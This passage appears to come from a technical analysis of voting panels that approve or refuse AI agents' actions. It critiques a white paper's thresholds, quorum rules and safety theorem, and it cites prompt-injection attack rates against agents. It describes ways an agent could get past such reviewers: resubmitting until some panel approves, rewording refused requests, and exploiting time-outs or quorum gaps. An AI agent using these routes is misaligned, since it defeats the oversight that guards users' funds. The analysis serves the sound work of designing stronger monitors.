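An agent's safety also depends on how well it resists attacks without a reviewer. For Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 720 attacks through planted instructions on each of several agents. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Against the Claude models, an average of 0.09% succeeded even without a reviewer, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to block. The same panel could therefore look essential or unnecessary depending on the agent, and Huang and colleagues don't name the one they used in their agent test.

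### Benchmarks for reviewers

*AgentTrust* (2026) compares fixed rules alone with rules plus a language model. On 630 independent scenarios, adding the model cut false approvals from 6.4% to 0.3% but raised false refusals from 2.1% to 4.8%. On AgentTrust's own benchmark, false approvals fell from 5.4% to 0.8% and false refusals rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. The paper attributes the extra refusals to missing context, such as a project's policies.

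They also tried consulting the model only when the rules returned a warning or called for review. This kept about 80% of the reduction in false approvals, with about 30% of the extra false refusals. On their own benchmark, that works out to roughly 1.7% false approvals and 4.3% false refusals. A panel could save money in the same way by using language models only for requests that a program can't settle.

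*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether a reviewer can tell an authorized action from an unauthorized one when the operation is the same, much as in the invoice case. Each of the 40 scenarios has four versions, and a reviewer passes a scenario only by judging all four correctly. Asking a model directly passed 22 scenarios, while the best method, schema review, passed 34. A reviewer that recognizes dangerous operations may therefore still be poor at checking permission.

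### When only one request in 1,000 is harmful

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate reviewer refuses are legitimate. Suppose agents submit 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Auto mode's published error rates are 17% for harmful requests and 0.4% for legitimate ones. A reviewer with those rates would stop 83 harmful requests and let 17 through. It would also refuse about 400 of the 99,900 legitimate requests, so 83% of its 483 refusals would be wrong.

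In general, if p is the share of harmful requests, a the false approval rate and r the false refusal rate, the share of refusals that hit legitimate requests is

(1 − p) × r / [(1 − p) × r + p × (1 − a)]

Here are the results for four pairs of published rates. The rates come from different test sets, so the table is not a ranking.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Share of refusals that are wrong |
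|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 17 | 400 | 83% |
| Auto mode, quick check only | 7 | 8,492 | 99% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 6 | 2,098 | 96% |
| AgentTrust, rules and model | fewer than 1 | 4,795 | 98% |

The share of auto mode's refusals that are wrong depends heavily on p, the share of requests that are harmful. Huang and colleagues report a harmful action rate of 8.2% without their system. If p were that high, only about 5% of auto mode's refusals would be wrong. A test set with many harmful actions can therefore make a reviewer's refusals look much more trustworthy than they would be in daily use.

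Because harmful requests are rare, calling a full panel for every request is also wasteful. At the white paper's prices, a panel of five language models would cost $5,000 to $50,000 to review all 100,000 requests. If auto mode's quick check ran first and the panel voted only on the roughly 8,600 requests the check flagged, the votes would cost about $430 to $4,300. But the panel would never see the seven harmful requests the check missed.

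### How to test whether a panel beats its best member

Adding reviewers can make the result worse. Take a panel of three that consists of auto mode and two people like Anthropic's testers, with independent errors. Under majority rule, the panel stops a dangerous command only if at least two members refuse it. Auto mode alone stops 89%, but the panel would stop

0.89 × (1 − 0.864²) + 0.11 × 0.136² ≈ 23%

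The testers would add little even if one refusal were enough to stop a command. They caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so adding their votes would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A useful experiment therefore has to compare the panel with its best member, not with an average one. Researchers have made this comparison for judges of language tasks, but apparently not for agent actions. It could work like this:

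1. Collect harmful and legitimate requests, including pairs that differ only in what the user authorized. People with access to the full facts decide the right answers in advance. For the invoice case, they would call the supplier.
2. Split the requests in half. Use the first half to find the best single reviewer and to adjust every reviewer and the panel so that each refuses 1% of legitimate requests.
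3. On the second half, compare one vote by the best reviewer, five votes by the same reviewer and one vote each by five different reviewers. The five repeated votes show whether a panel's advantage comes from different reviewers or just from more checking.
4. Count the harmful requests that only the panel caught and those that only the best reviewer caught.

The adjustment in step 2 is needed because a stricter reviewer catches more harmful actions even if it is no better at distinguishing them from legitimate ones. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) recommends setting a limit on false refusals before comparing reviewers, because a comparison at default settings mostly measures how strict each one is. In its test, one model blocked 6% of legitimate calls and still missed the only attack.

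The experiment needs many more harmful requests than Anthropic's 52. Suppose that out of every 100 harmful requests, the best reviewer misses 10, and the panel catches 6 of those but misses 2 that the reviewer caught. The panel's false approval rate is then 6%, compared with the reviewer's 10%. Researchers need about 390 harmful requests in the second half to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. They also need about 10,000 legitimate requests there to measure a 1% false refusal rate to within 0.2 percentage points. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, researchers would need about 390,000 ordinary requests to find 390 harmful ones, so most of the harmful cases would have to be synthetic.

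A second round with live agents could separate the effect of the vote from that of self-healing, which Huang and colleagues tested together. The agents would work with no reviewer, with the best single reviewer and with the panel, each time with self-healing on and off. If self-healing alone reduced harmful actions as much as self-healing with the panel, the vote would have contributed little.

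## How the approval threshold trades false approvals against false refusals

A panel's error rates depend on how often its auditors are wrong and how many approvals an action needs. With a higher threshold, the panel approves fewer harmful actions but also refuses more legitimate ones. When auditors make mistakes independently, both effects follow from simple arithmetic.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

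The usual argument for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. It assumes a question with one right and one wrong answer, and an odd number of voters who each have the same probability p of being right, independently of the others. If p is above 1/2, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and that probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below 1/2, a larger group does worse, so a single voter is best.

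Adding two voters to an odd panel changes the verdict only if the existing panel was split by one vote and both new voters side with the minority. The change can correct a wrong verdict or spoil a right one. If each voter is right with probability p, the ratio of corrections to spoiled verdicts is p to 1 − p, so with p = 0.8 there are four corrections for each spoiled verdict.

For a majority vote to be more accurate than a single auditor, auditors must be right more than half the time on harmful requests and also on legitimate ones, because an auditor can be good at recognizing harmful requests and bad at recognizing legitimate ones. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so a majority vote among more such testers would have caught even fewer.

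The theorem also requires auditors to err independently, which is doubtful when they are built on similar language models. The calculations below assume independence anyway, so they are mostly too optimistic for such auditors.

### Five auditors, four thresholds

Let a be the probability that one auditor approves a harmful request. The probability that three particular auditors on a panel of five approve it and the other two refuse is a³(1 − a)². There are ten ways to choose the three, so the probability of exactly three approvals is 10a³(1 − a)². In general, on a panel of n auditors where an action needs q approvals,

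P(false approval) = Σ C(n, k) aᵏ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from q to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k auditors out of n. If r is the probability that one auditor refuses a legitimate request, the panel refuses it when fewer than q auditors approve:

P(false refusal) = Σ C(n, k) (1 − r)ᵏ rⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to q − 1

The table below assumes a = 20% and r = 10%. These rates are similar to some published results for single reviewers, but they were not measured on any panel. Anthropic's auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions, and *AgentTrust* refused 9% of legitimate actions on its own benchmark. The last two columns apply the rates to 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

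| Approvals needed | False approvals | False refusals | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 (single reviewer) | 20% | 10% | 20 | 9,990 |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.05% | 26 | 46 |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% | 6 | 855 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.67% | 8.1% | fewer than 1 | 8,138 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41% | fewer than 1 | 40,910 |

A simple majority vote produces fewer false approvals and fewer false refusals than a single reviewer. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false approvals, but it lets any one of five auditors block a legitimate action by mistake, which happens on 41% of legitimate requests.

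In an October 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues compared voting rules for checking reasoning rather than actions. On 200 annotated reasoning traces, ensembles of language models were right 68.7% of the time with a majority rule, 68.7% with a supermajority and 45.6% with unanimity. The best single model reached 67.7%. The choice between majority and supermajority may still matter, because accuracy counts false approvals and false refusals equally. The supermajority rule may have approved fewer bad traces and refused more good ones.

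### Which threshold is worth its cost?

Raising the threshold from three approvals to four affects only the requests that get exactly three. In the example, about 5 of those are harmful and about 7,280 are legitimate. If each wrong refusal costs $5 in staff time, the stricter rule costs about $36,400 and prevents about five harmful actions, or about $7,100 per action prevented. The stricter rule saves money if a typical harmful action would cost more than that.

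By the same calculation, requiring a third approval becomes worthwhile at about $200, and requiring a fifth at about $256,000. If a wrongly approved payment is lost, a payment of $4,800 should need three approvals and one of $48,000 should need four. These limits depend heavily on how common harmful requests are. If one request in 100 were harmful instead of one in 1,000, requiring a fourth approval would be worthwhile from about $700.

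So a company could require more approvals for larger amounts, as it probably already does with signatures. In Huang and colleagues' design, high-stakes decisions go to more expensive auditors but don't need more approvals.

A larger panel can reduce both errors. Requiring six approvals out of nine gives 0.31% false approvals and 0.83% false refusals. Compared with three out of five, this gives about the same rate of false refusals and one nineteenth of the false approvals, but it needs four more votes per request. With language models as auditors, the extra votes cost $0.04 to $0.40 per request at the white paper's prices.

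### The white paper's three rules

The white paper's three approval rules match different rows of the table. The majority rule for agent actions gives 5.8% false approvals, and the two-thirds rule for audits gives 0.67%. The sample contract, with its two approvers, gives 26%, a higher rate than a single auditor gives.

The contract's rule also gets weaker as the panel grows, because it always requires two approvals. If nine auditors review a harmful request and each independently has a 20% chance of approving it, the chance that at least two approve is 56%. With 20 auditors, it is 93%. An agent that can choose its auditors can keep asking until two approve. A threshold set as a share of the panel avoids this problem, provided that auditors who refuse are counted in the panel.

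Huang and colleagues write two thirds as 0.66 in their voting rule and as 0.67 in a sample program for customers. Two approvals out of three (0.6667) pass the first threshold but fail the second, which requires a panel of three to be unanimous. At the assumed error rates, moving from 0.66 to 0.67 on a panel of three lowers false approvals from 10.4% to 0.8% and raises false refusals from 2.8% to 27.1%. The higher threshold also requires one more approval on panels of six and nine. Writing the rule as a whole number of votes for each panel size would avoid this discrepancy.

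### Asking again until a panel says yes

All these figures are for a single vote, but the white paper sets no limit on retries. Against new panels with independent errors, a harmful request with false approval rate f gets through at least once in t tries with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵗ

| Tries | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 0.67% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 16% | 2.0% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 26% | 3.3% | 0.16% |
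| 10 | 45% | 6.5% | 0.32% |

An agent can afford ten tries, since ten panels of five language models cost between $0.50 and $5 at the white paper's prices, and it stands to gain $48,000 in the invoice case. The real chance of a false approval could be higher than the table shows if each refusal comes with reasons, because the agent can then write its next justification to answer them. It could also be lower, because if one panel refuses for lack of evidence, the next will probably refuse for the same reason.

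The white paper's self-healing loop stops after five rounds by default, which is the closest thing the paper has to a limit on repeated attempts. If the same limit applied to refused actions, a harmful request would still have a 26% chance of being approved under the majority rule.

Banning retries would be too strict, because a second vote can approve legitimate requests that the first refused. Suppose an action needs four approvals out of five and the agent may ask twice. The false approval rate is 1.3% and the false refusal rate is 0.7%. Both are lower than with a single vote at three of five, and a legitimate request needs only 5.4 auditor ballots on average. This works because the agent gets only one retry.

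A more robust rule is to count votes from all panels together. When the agent resubmits the same request, a new panel votes, but the action runs only if a majority of all votes so far are approvals. A harmful request that failed by two votes to three would need at least four approvals from the next panel, which happens 0.67% of the time. A harmful request's total chance of approval stays at about 6%, no matter how often the agent resubmits it. A legitimate request that failed by two to three would also need at least four approvals, but it would get them 92% of the time.

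For this to work, the protocol has to recognize a repeated request even if the agent asks for $47,900 instead of $48,000 or rewords its reasons. The count should therefore be tied to the invoice and the recipient's account, not to the request's text. Huang and colleagues' detector, which flags an agent as stuck when two consecutive outputs are more than 95% similar in meaning, could help find reworded requests. The count should restart only when there is new evidence from someone other than the agent, such as a record of a phone call to the supplier.

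### Recomputing the white paper's pass probability

Huang and colleagues have their own formula for the probability that a panel passes a valid segment (one piece of a reasoning trace). It accounts for adversaries, who always vote incorrectly, as well as honest auditors who are right or wrong. Their example has five human seats, each with a 10% chance of being held by an adversary, and honest humans err 30% of the time. With a threshold of 0.66, at least four of the five votes must be correct. They report a pass probability of 0.847.

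The formula gives less than half of that. With two or more adversaries on the panel, four correct votes are impossible, so only two cases contribute:

| Adversaries on the panel | Probability | Chance of four correct votes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.590 | 0.528 | 0.312 |
| One | 0.328 | 0.240 | 0.079 |
| Two or more | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.391 |

A seat votes correctly if it is honest and makes no mistake, which has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The probability of at least four correct votes out of five is then 5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵, which is again 0.391. A looser threshold doesn't explain the printed number either, since a simple majority with no adversaries would give 0.837.

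The formula covers only valid segments, so 0.39 isn't the panel's overall accuracy. For an approval panel it is equally important how often a harmful request passes. This table applies the same assumptions to both kinds of request:

| Share of adversaries | Legitimate passes, 4 of 5 | Harmful passes, 4 of 5 | Legitimate passes, 3 of 5 | Harmful passes, 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.8% | 3.1% | 83.7% | 16.3% |
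| 10% | 39.1% | 6.6% | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| 30% | 17.5% | 20.0% | 48.1% | 51.9% |

When 10% of auditors are adversaries, the two-thirds rule blocks most harmful requests but also most legitimate ones. When 30% are, harmful requests are more likely to be approved than legitimate ones under either rule, so the company would get better results by reversing the panel's verdicts.

### Why more seats don't help

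The natural response to a weak panel is to enlarge it. With any fixed share as the threshold, this helps legitimate requests in the long run only if each seat is right more often than that share. If ρ is the share of adversaries, ε the error rate of honest auditors and τ the threshold, the condition is

(1 − ρ)(1 − ε) > τ

In the white paper's example the left side is 0.63 and the threshold 0.66, so the condition fails. With 30% adversaries, the left side is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is too low even for a simple majority. Here is the chance that a legitimate request passes as the panel grows:

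| Human seats | Two-thirds rule, 10% adversaries | Majority, 10% adversaries | Majority, 30% adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% (4 needed) | 73% | 48% |
| 9 | 56% (6 needed) | 79% | 48% |
| 21 | 46% (14 needed) | 89% | 46% |
| 99 | 26% (66 needed) | 99.6% | 42% |

Under the two-thirds rule, the chance rises from five seats to nine because of rounding. Two-thirds of five rounds up to four votes, or 80%, while two-thirds of nine is exactly six, or 67%, so the smaller panel has a much stricter threshold. Beyond nine seats, the chance falls toward zero as the panel grows.

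At a human error rate of 30%, the two-thirds rule fails this condition once adversaries hold more than about 6% of the seats, while a majority rule fails it above about 29%. Huang and colleagues claim correct results with up to 30% adversaries, which is just above the majority rule's limit.

The two-thirds threshold comes from Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of how a network can agree even when some of its members are faulty or lie. In the classic setting, honest computers all calculate the same correct answer, so the network only has to outvote the dishonest ones. Honest human auditors, however, disagree with each other. On a panel of five with one adversary, the other four must all be right to reach the threshold, which happens 24% of the time at a 30% error rate.

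These results apply only to segments that human auditors judge. For programs and language models, the white paper assumes no adversaries, and it gives language models a 5% error rate. Under the two-thirds rule, five language models would then pass a valid segment 97.7% of the time. The weak result for human auditors still matters because high-stakes agent decisions go to humans. The assumption of no adversaries is also generous, since someone in an open network might run a dishonest model.

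In one place, the white paper makes larger panels look less accurate than they are. For majority votes by human auditors with no adversaries, it gives an upper bound on the chance of a wrong verdict of 57% with seven seats and 19% with 21 seats. These bounds are correct but very loose, since the exact values are 12.6% and 2.6%.

### What the safety theorem guarantees

The central theorem in the white paper has a statistical part and an economic part. The statistical part concerns whole reasoning traces, each made up of many segments. A trace passes if its passing segments make up at least a share β of the total weight. Under a condition on the expected vote, the theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that any trace fails during a given period.

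In both the proof and the paper's summary, "fails" means rejecting a valid trace, so the theorem limits false refusals but not false approvals. A network that approved everything would satisfy the guarantee. To cover harmful actions, the theorem would need a second condition that keeps the expected vote for a bad trace far enough below the threshold. In the October 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues plot false positives against β for one set of parameters, but they don't include them in the theorem.

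The proof also contains an error. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent terms is likely to fall below its average. For the weighted vote W with segment weights w, average μ and threshold W_β, the inequality is

P(W < W_β) ≤ exp(−2(μ − W_β)² / Σw²)

Huang and colleagues state the limit correctly at first, but in the proof of the theorem they replace the sum of squared weights, Σw², with the variance of the vote, which is at most a quarter as large. This makes the limit look much stronger than it is.

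For example, a single vote by five language models passes a legitimate request 97.7% of the time, so it wrongly refuses one in 44. If we treat this vote as a trace with one segment of weight 1 and set β to 0.6, the variance is 0.977 × 0.023, or about 0.022. The bound in the proof then puts the chance of a wrong refusal at no more than exp(−2 × 0.377² / 0.022), or about one in 400,000, which is far below the actual rate. The correct bound is 75%, which holds but is too loose to be useful.

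With the correct inequality, the theorem's condition becomes

μ − W_β ≥ √(½ Σw² × ln(N / target))

where N is the expected number of traces in the period and the target is the acceptable chance of any wrong rejection. For 1,440 traces a day and a target of 1%, a trace with a single segment of weight 1 would need a gap of 2.4 between its expected vote and the threshold. The gap can't be larger than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for it.

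Long traces are different, because the passed segments can make up for a few failures. For example, programs might check 65% of a trace's segments, language models 30% and humans 5%, which is within the white paper's estimates of the workload. With equal weights and 10% adversaries among the humans, segments pass 96% of the time on average, although those checked by humans pass only 39% of the time. At β = 0.6, the corrected condition holds for traces of 46 or more segments. A guarantee against rejecting valid traces is therefore possible for long traces, as long as humans judge few of the segments.

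A panel votes once on an entire action request, so there are no other segments to make up for a wrong vote. If the stakes are high, the panel may consist entirely of humans. The binomial formulas give the panel's exact rates of false approval and false refusal, so a company that has measured how often its auditors are wrong can choose the panel size and threshold directly from these formulas.

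## How missing votes, unequal weights and separate criteria change the result

The binomial formulas assume that every auditor votes, that all votes count equally and that each auditor answers a single yes-or-no question. But some auditors will be offline, and Huang and colleagues weight votes by stake and have auditors judge three criteria. Each difference can change a panel's verdict even if no auditor changes its judgment.

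### When a refusal helps an action pass

Suppose a panel has ten seats, needs five votes for a quorum, and decides by a majority of the votes cast. If four auditors approve the $48,000 payment and the other six don't answer, the panel is one vote short of a quorum and has made no decision. If a fifth auditor then votes against the payment, the quorum is met and the payment passes by four votes to one.

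An auditor who suspects fraud therefore does better by staying silent. Voting theorists call this the no-show paradox, which *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy proofness* traces to Fishburn and Brams (1983). In the model in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010), opponents of a change who expect to lose stay at home, so a rule meant to raise turnout lowers it. In *Turnout and quorum in referenda*, this effect can be so strong that expected turnout exceeds the required level only if the requirement is removed.

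Sealed votes don't prevent this tactic. They hide how others have voted, but anyone can count them because each one goes on the blockchain when submitted. Huang and colleagues also have auditors open their votes during a set period after voting closes. An auditor with a sealed refusal could see four approvals opened and then leave its own vote unopened. *Legitimacy of collective decisions* (2023) calls such behaviour quorum busting and shows that it can defeat majority rule when members vote in turn. In the TRUST design, an auditor who seals a vote and doesn't open it forfeits its stake for that round, but there is no stated penalty for never voting. The protocol could also count sealed votes towards the quorum whether or not they are opened, so that an auditor would gain nothing by leaving its vote unopened.

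A low quorum also lets a few auditors decide. With a quorum of five, three of the ten auditors can approve a request. If each auditor approves 20% of harmful requests, a full panel of ten that needs six approvals lets 0.64% of them through. If only five auditors vote, 5.8% get through. Raising the quorum to eight would prevent this, but any three auditors could then block a decision by not voting.

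A better rule is an approval quorum, which requires a fixed number of approvals, such as six out of ten seats, so that an extra refusal can never help an action pass. Maniquet and Morelli (2015) find that this avoids the drawbacks of a participation quorum. *Referendums in Europe*, a survey of legal rules, also favors approval quorums, because under a participation quorum opponents of a proposal call for abstention even when they are a small minority. However, *Turnout and quorum in referenda* finds the two kinds of quorum essentially equivalent, and a literature review in *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* cites work in which approval quorums also encourage strategic abstention.

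These models describe citizens who have preferences and find voting burdensome, whereas auditors judge facts and earn fees, so the findings about turnout may not apply to auditors. The arithmetic of the ten-seat example does apply. Even when the number of approvals required is fixed, an auditor who doesn't vote still blocks the action just as one who refuses does, but without giving the agent a reason it can act on. Paying auditors only for the ballots they submit would help.

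### Abstentions

An auditor who votes "cannot tell" has at least looked at the request, unlike one who never answers. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) lists four groups that a voting body can measure its approvals against. Suppose a network has ten seats. One is vacant, one auditor doesn't answer, three vote "cannot tell", four approve and one refuses.

| Approvals counted against | Result |
|---|---|
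| All seats | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Filled seats | 4 of 9, or 44% |
| Auditors who answered | 4 of 8, or 50% |
| Auditors who approved or refused | 4 of 5, or 80% |

The action passes only in the last row, whether the rule requires a majority or two-thirds. In the other three rows, abstaining has the same effect as refusing.

For a sensitive action, "cannot tell" should count as a refusal. Three auditors have reported that evidence is missing, and leaving them out would hide their doubts behind an 80% approval. Leaving an auditor out makes sense only if the reason is unrelated to the action, such as a conflict of interest, and the protocol should then draw a replacement.

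The voting rule in the TRUST white paper adds up the approving auditors' shares of the total stake, but doesn't specify whether that total includes auditors whose votes are missing. If it does, a missing vote has the same effect as a refusal. If it doesn't, a single approval could be 100% of the opened votes, and without a participation quorum the action would pass.

### When time runs out

Huang and colleagues set periods for submitting and opening votes, but give no rule for when too few votes arrive. The agent could then treat the action as refused, go ahead with it, or ask a person.

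To compare these, suppose each of five auditors has a 20% chance of missing the deadline. As before, an auditor who answers approves 20% of harmful requests and refuses 10% of legitimate ones. In all but the first two rows of the table, a vote is valid if at least three auditors answer, and the majority of those who answer decides. For 5.8% of requests, fewer than three answer. The person in the last row makes errors at the same rates as an auditor.

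| Rule | False approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody misses the deadline, three approvals needed | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Missing votes count as refusals, three approvals needed | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| Too few votes: refuse | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| Too few votes: allow | 10.9% | 3.0% |
| Too few votes: ask a person | 6.3% | 3.6% |

Allowing the action after a time-out gives more than twice as many false approvals as refusing it. The real gap could be much larger, because an attacker could cause time-outs by flooding the network with requests. Even without an attack, Huang and colleagues expect delays to grow during peak demand.

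Asking a person gives the best balance in this example. At the white paper's prices, escalating roughly 5,800 of 100,000 requests would cost between $5,800 and $58,000. But the person may not answer either, so the protocol still needs a final default. For payments and deletions, that default should be to refuse. Allowing the action by default makes sense only if waiting would do more harm than a mistake, as when the action is to suspend an account that someone is emptying.

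A panel could also reduce time-outs by deciding before everyone has voted. In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026) treat a quorum as a way to infer from the votes so far how likely it is that a majority of the whole group agrees. Their best rule stops the vote when the lead is large enough for the current turnout and the time left.

Their formula requires a panel with an odd number of members and treats every possible number of approvals as equally likely beforehand. For a panel of nine, the chance that a majority of all nine would approve is 251/252, or 99.6%, after four approvals and no refusals. After four approvals and one refusal, it is 97.6%. A participation quorum of five would accept the second result but reject the first, even though the first is stronger evidence of majority approval, because only four members voted.

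Bhatt and colleagues tested their rule on referendums in Polkadot, a blockchain network. With a 2% error tolerance, it would have settled the median referendum on day 11 of 28, 15 days sooner than the existing mechanism, and changed the outcome in fewer than 2% of cases. However, they assume that when people vote is unrelated to how they vote. That may be wrong for an approval panel, since careful auditors are slower and might also refuse more often. The rule also predicts only what the majority thinks, and the majority may be mistaken about the payment.

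### Stake as voting weight

Suppose five auditors have stakes of 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10, and an action needs two thirds of the total stake to be approved. The two largest holders have 70 between them, so they can approve an action that the other three refuse. The largest holder can also block any action alone, because the others have only 60.

These weights make the panel less accurate if all five auditors are equally good. An action passes if the largest holder approves and either the second-largest or all three small holders do too. With the same auditor error rates as before, this gives 4.1% false approvals and 12.4% false refusals, compared with 0.67% and 8.1% when votes are equal and four approvals are needed.

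In the white paper's design, a larger stake raises both an auditor's chance of joining the panel and the weight of its vote. In a large network, an auditor with a stake of 40 is about four times as likely to join as one with a stake of 10, and its vote has four times the weight, so it has roughly 16 times the influence on average.

The paper's formula for the panel's pass probability counts every seat equally, regardless of stake. The paper also ignores stake when it claims that a five-seat panel can tolerate one faulty auditor. If that auditor holds 40% of the stake, it can block every action.

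Stake gives auditors something to lose, but it isn't evidence of good judgement, and anyone with enough money can buy more. Huang and colleagues mention maximum stakes without giving a figure. A limit of 25 would make the stakes in the example 25, 25, 10, 10 and 10. The largest holder could no longer block an action alone, and the two largest could no longer approve one by themselves. It would be simpler still to draw auditors by stake and give each of them an equal vote.

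### Accuracy as voting weight

If auditors differ in accuracy, the better ones should have more influence. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out how much. As *Ranking of weighted majority rules* restates their result, the best rule is a weighted majority in which an expert who is right with probability p has the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

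An auditor who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. With natural logarithms and the white paper's error rates, a language model that is right 95% of the time gets 2.94, and a person who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The model should therefore outvote three such people, but not four. A program that never errs would get infinite weight, which makes sense when it checks a sum but not when it judges a user's intentions.

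Consider a panel of one such language model and four people, and suppose each person deposits four times as much as the model's operator:

| Rule | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | 90.3% |
| Votes weighted by stake | 90.3% |
| Language model alone | 95.0% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 95.4% |

With equal votes, the four people make the panel worse than its best member, the model. With accuracy weights, the panel does slightly better than the model, because the people overrule it only when all four agree. Stake weights don't help here, and the white paper requires larger stakes from people than from language models, although it assigns people a higher error rate.

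Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, derive the same weights on two conditions: voters choose independently, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Approval requests fail the second condition if only one in 1,000 is harmful. Approving a harmful action and rejecting a safe one also do different amounts of harm. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, also by Nitzan and Paroush, links the best rule to the decision maker's preferences, and in some cases that rule is a qualified majority.

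For an approval panel, this means giving approvals and refusals different weights. If an auditor approves a share a of harmful requests and refuses a share r of legitimate ones, an approval adds ln((1 − r)/a) and a refusal subtracts ln((1 − a)/r). The action should run if the total exceeds

ln[(p × cost of a false approval) / ((1 − p) × cost of a false refusal)]

where p is now the share of harmful requests. With a = 20% and r = 10%, an approval adds 1.50 and a refusal subtracts 2.08. For a $48,000 payment and a $5 wrong refusal, the total must exceed 2.26. Three approvals and two refusals give only 0.35, while four and one give 3.94. The formula therefore requires four approvals, just as the cost comparison for equal votes did, but it also works when every auditor has different error rates.

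Those rates are hard to measure. If an auditor gets 19 of 20 test cases right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 75% to 99.9%, which corresponds to weights from 1.1 to 6.7. Equal votes are probably safer until an auditor has judged several hundred cases with known answers. The white paper's reputation score can't replace such tests because it measures how often an auditor agrees with the consensus rather than with known answers.

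### Three passed criteria, no approvals

Suppose three auditors review the $48,000 payment, and each notices a different problem but misses the other two. One doubts that the money would reach the supplier, another notices that the amount is ten times the invoice, and the third sees that the second signature is missing.

| | Goal | Parameters | Policy | Whole action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | fail | pass | pass | refuse |
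| Auditor 2 | pass | fail | pass | refuse |
| Auditor 3 | pass | pass | fail | refuse |
| Majority | pass | pass | pass | refuse |

If three auditors vote separately on three criteria and each rejects a different one, every criterion passes by two to one and the payment goes out, although every auditor would refuse it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. In their example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Different majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the loss is bearable, yet nobody supports the purchase.

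Other voting methods can have the same problem as majority rule. List and Pettit prove that no voting method can always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements if it accepts any combination of rational individual views, treats all voters alike and decides every question in the same way. A group has to give up one of these requirements. It can let the votes on the criteria determine the outcome, for example, or appoint someone to decide when the results conflict.

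A high enough voting threshold also prevents the contradiction. For k questions, it must be above (k − 1)/k. The three criteria and the overall verdict make four questions, so each answer needs more than 75% of the votes. A panel of three must therefore be unanimous, and a panel of five needs at least four matching votes. The two-thirds rule is too weak because two votes out of three pass its 0.66 threshold. A high threshold leaves some questions undecided, but an approval panel can refuse the action when that happens.

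### Voting on each criterion or on the whole action

*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) compares the two methods by their error rates. Its model has two criteria. Each voter has the same probability of judging each criterion correctly, and all the judgments are independent. Here are the results for three auditors who judge each criterion correctly 80% of the time, with the same calculation extended to three criteria. The false approval rates are for harmful actions that fail exactly one criterion, since these are the hardest to catch.

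| Criteria | Vote on | False approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | each criterion | 9.3% | 19.7% |
| Two | the whole action | 6.9% | 29.5% |
| Three | each criterion | 8.3% | 28.1% |
| Three | the whole action | 4.5% | 48.2% |

Voting on each criterion separately is always more lenient than voting on the whole action, and Alabert and Farré prove that it is better when false approvals and false refusals matter equally. With three auditors and two criteria, voting on the whole action becomes better once false approvals' share of the total weight exceeds the auditors' accuracy. If the auditors are 80% accurate, false approvals must weigh more than four times as much as false refusals. With three criteria, the threshold rises to about 5.2 times.

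Weighting each error by its cost and by how common such requests are gives a ratio of about 9.6 for the $48,000 payment and just under 1 for a $4,800 payment. Auditors should therefore vote on the whole action for the large payment and on each criterion separately for the small one.

*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that it's unclear how much the dilemma matters in practice, but in the example with three criteria, the two methods disagree on 20% of legitimate requests. Larger panels help only if the auditors are accurate enough. When an auditor has less than a 50% chance of passing a legitimate action on all three criteria, a large panel will usually pass each criterion and still refuse the action. To reach 50%, an auditor needs about 79% accuracy per criterion (the cube root of 0.5), and the white paper's human auditors have only 70%.

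### When one failed criterion should be a veto

An action should run only if the panel finds that it meets all three criteria. The case for letting a single auditor's objection block an action is stronger when others can easily check the objection. For example, if a program reports that a payment lacks its second signature, that should block the payment however many auditors approve it, because their approvals can't replace the signature. The same applies if the receiving account isn't on the list of permitted recipients.

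One auditor's opinion that an action doesn't serve the user's goal shouldn't be enough to block it. If any auditor can veto an action, approval has to be unanimous, and a panel of five would wrongly refuse 41% of acceptable actions.

When objections cite specific evidence, the protocol could show them to every auditor after the sealed vote and then hold a second vote. In the invoice example, all three auditors would learn about the wrong amount and the missing signature. The first vote keeps their judgements independent, and the second helps prevent the panel from outvoting a correct observation that only one member made.

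### What Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees

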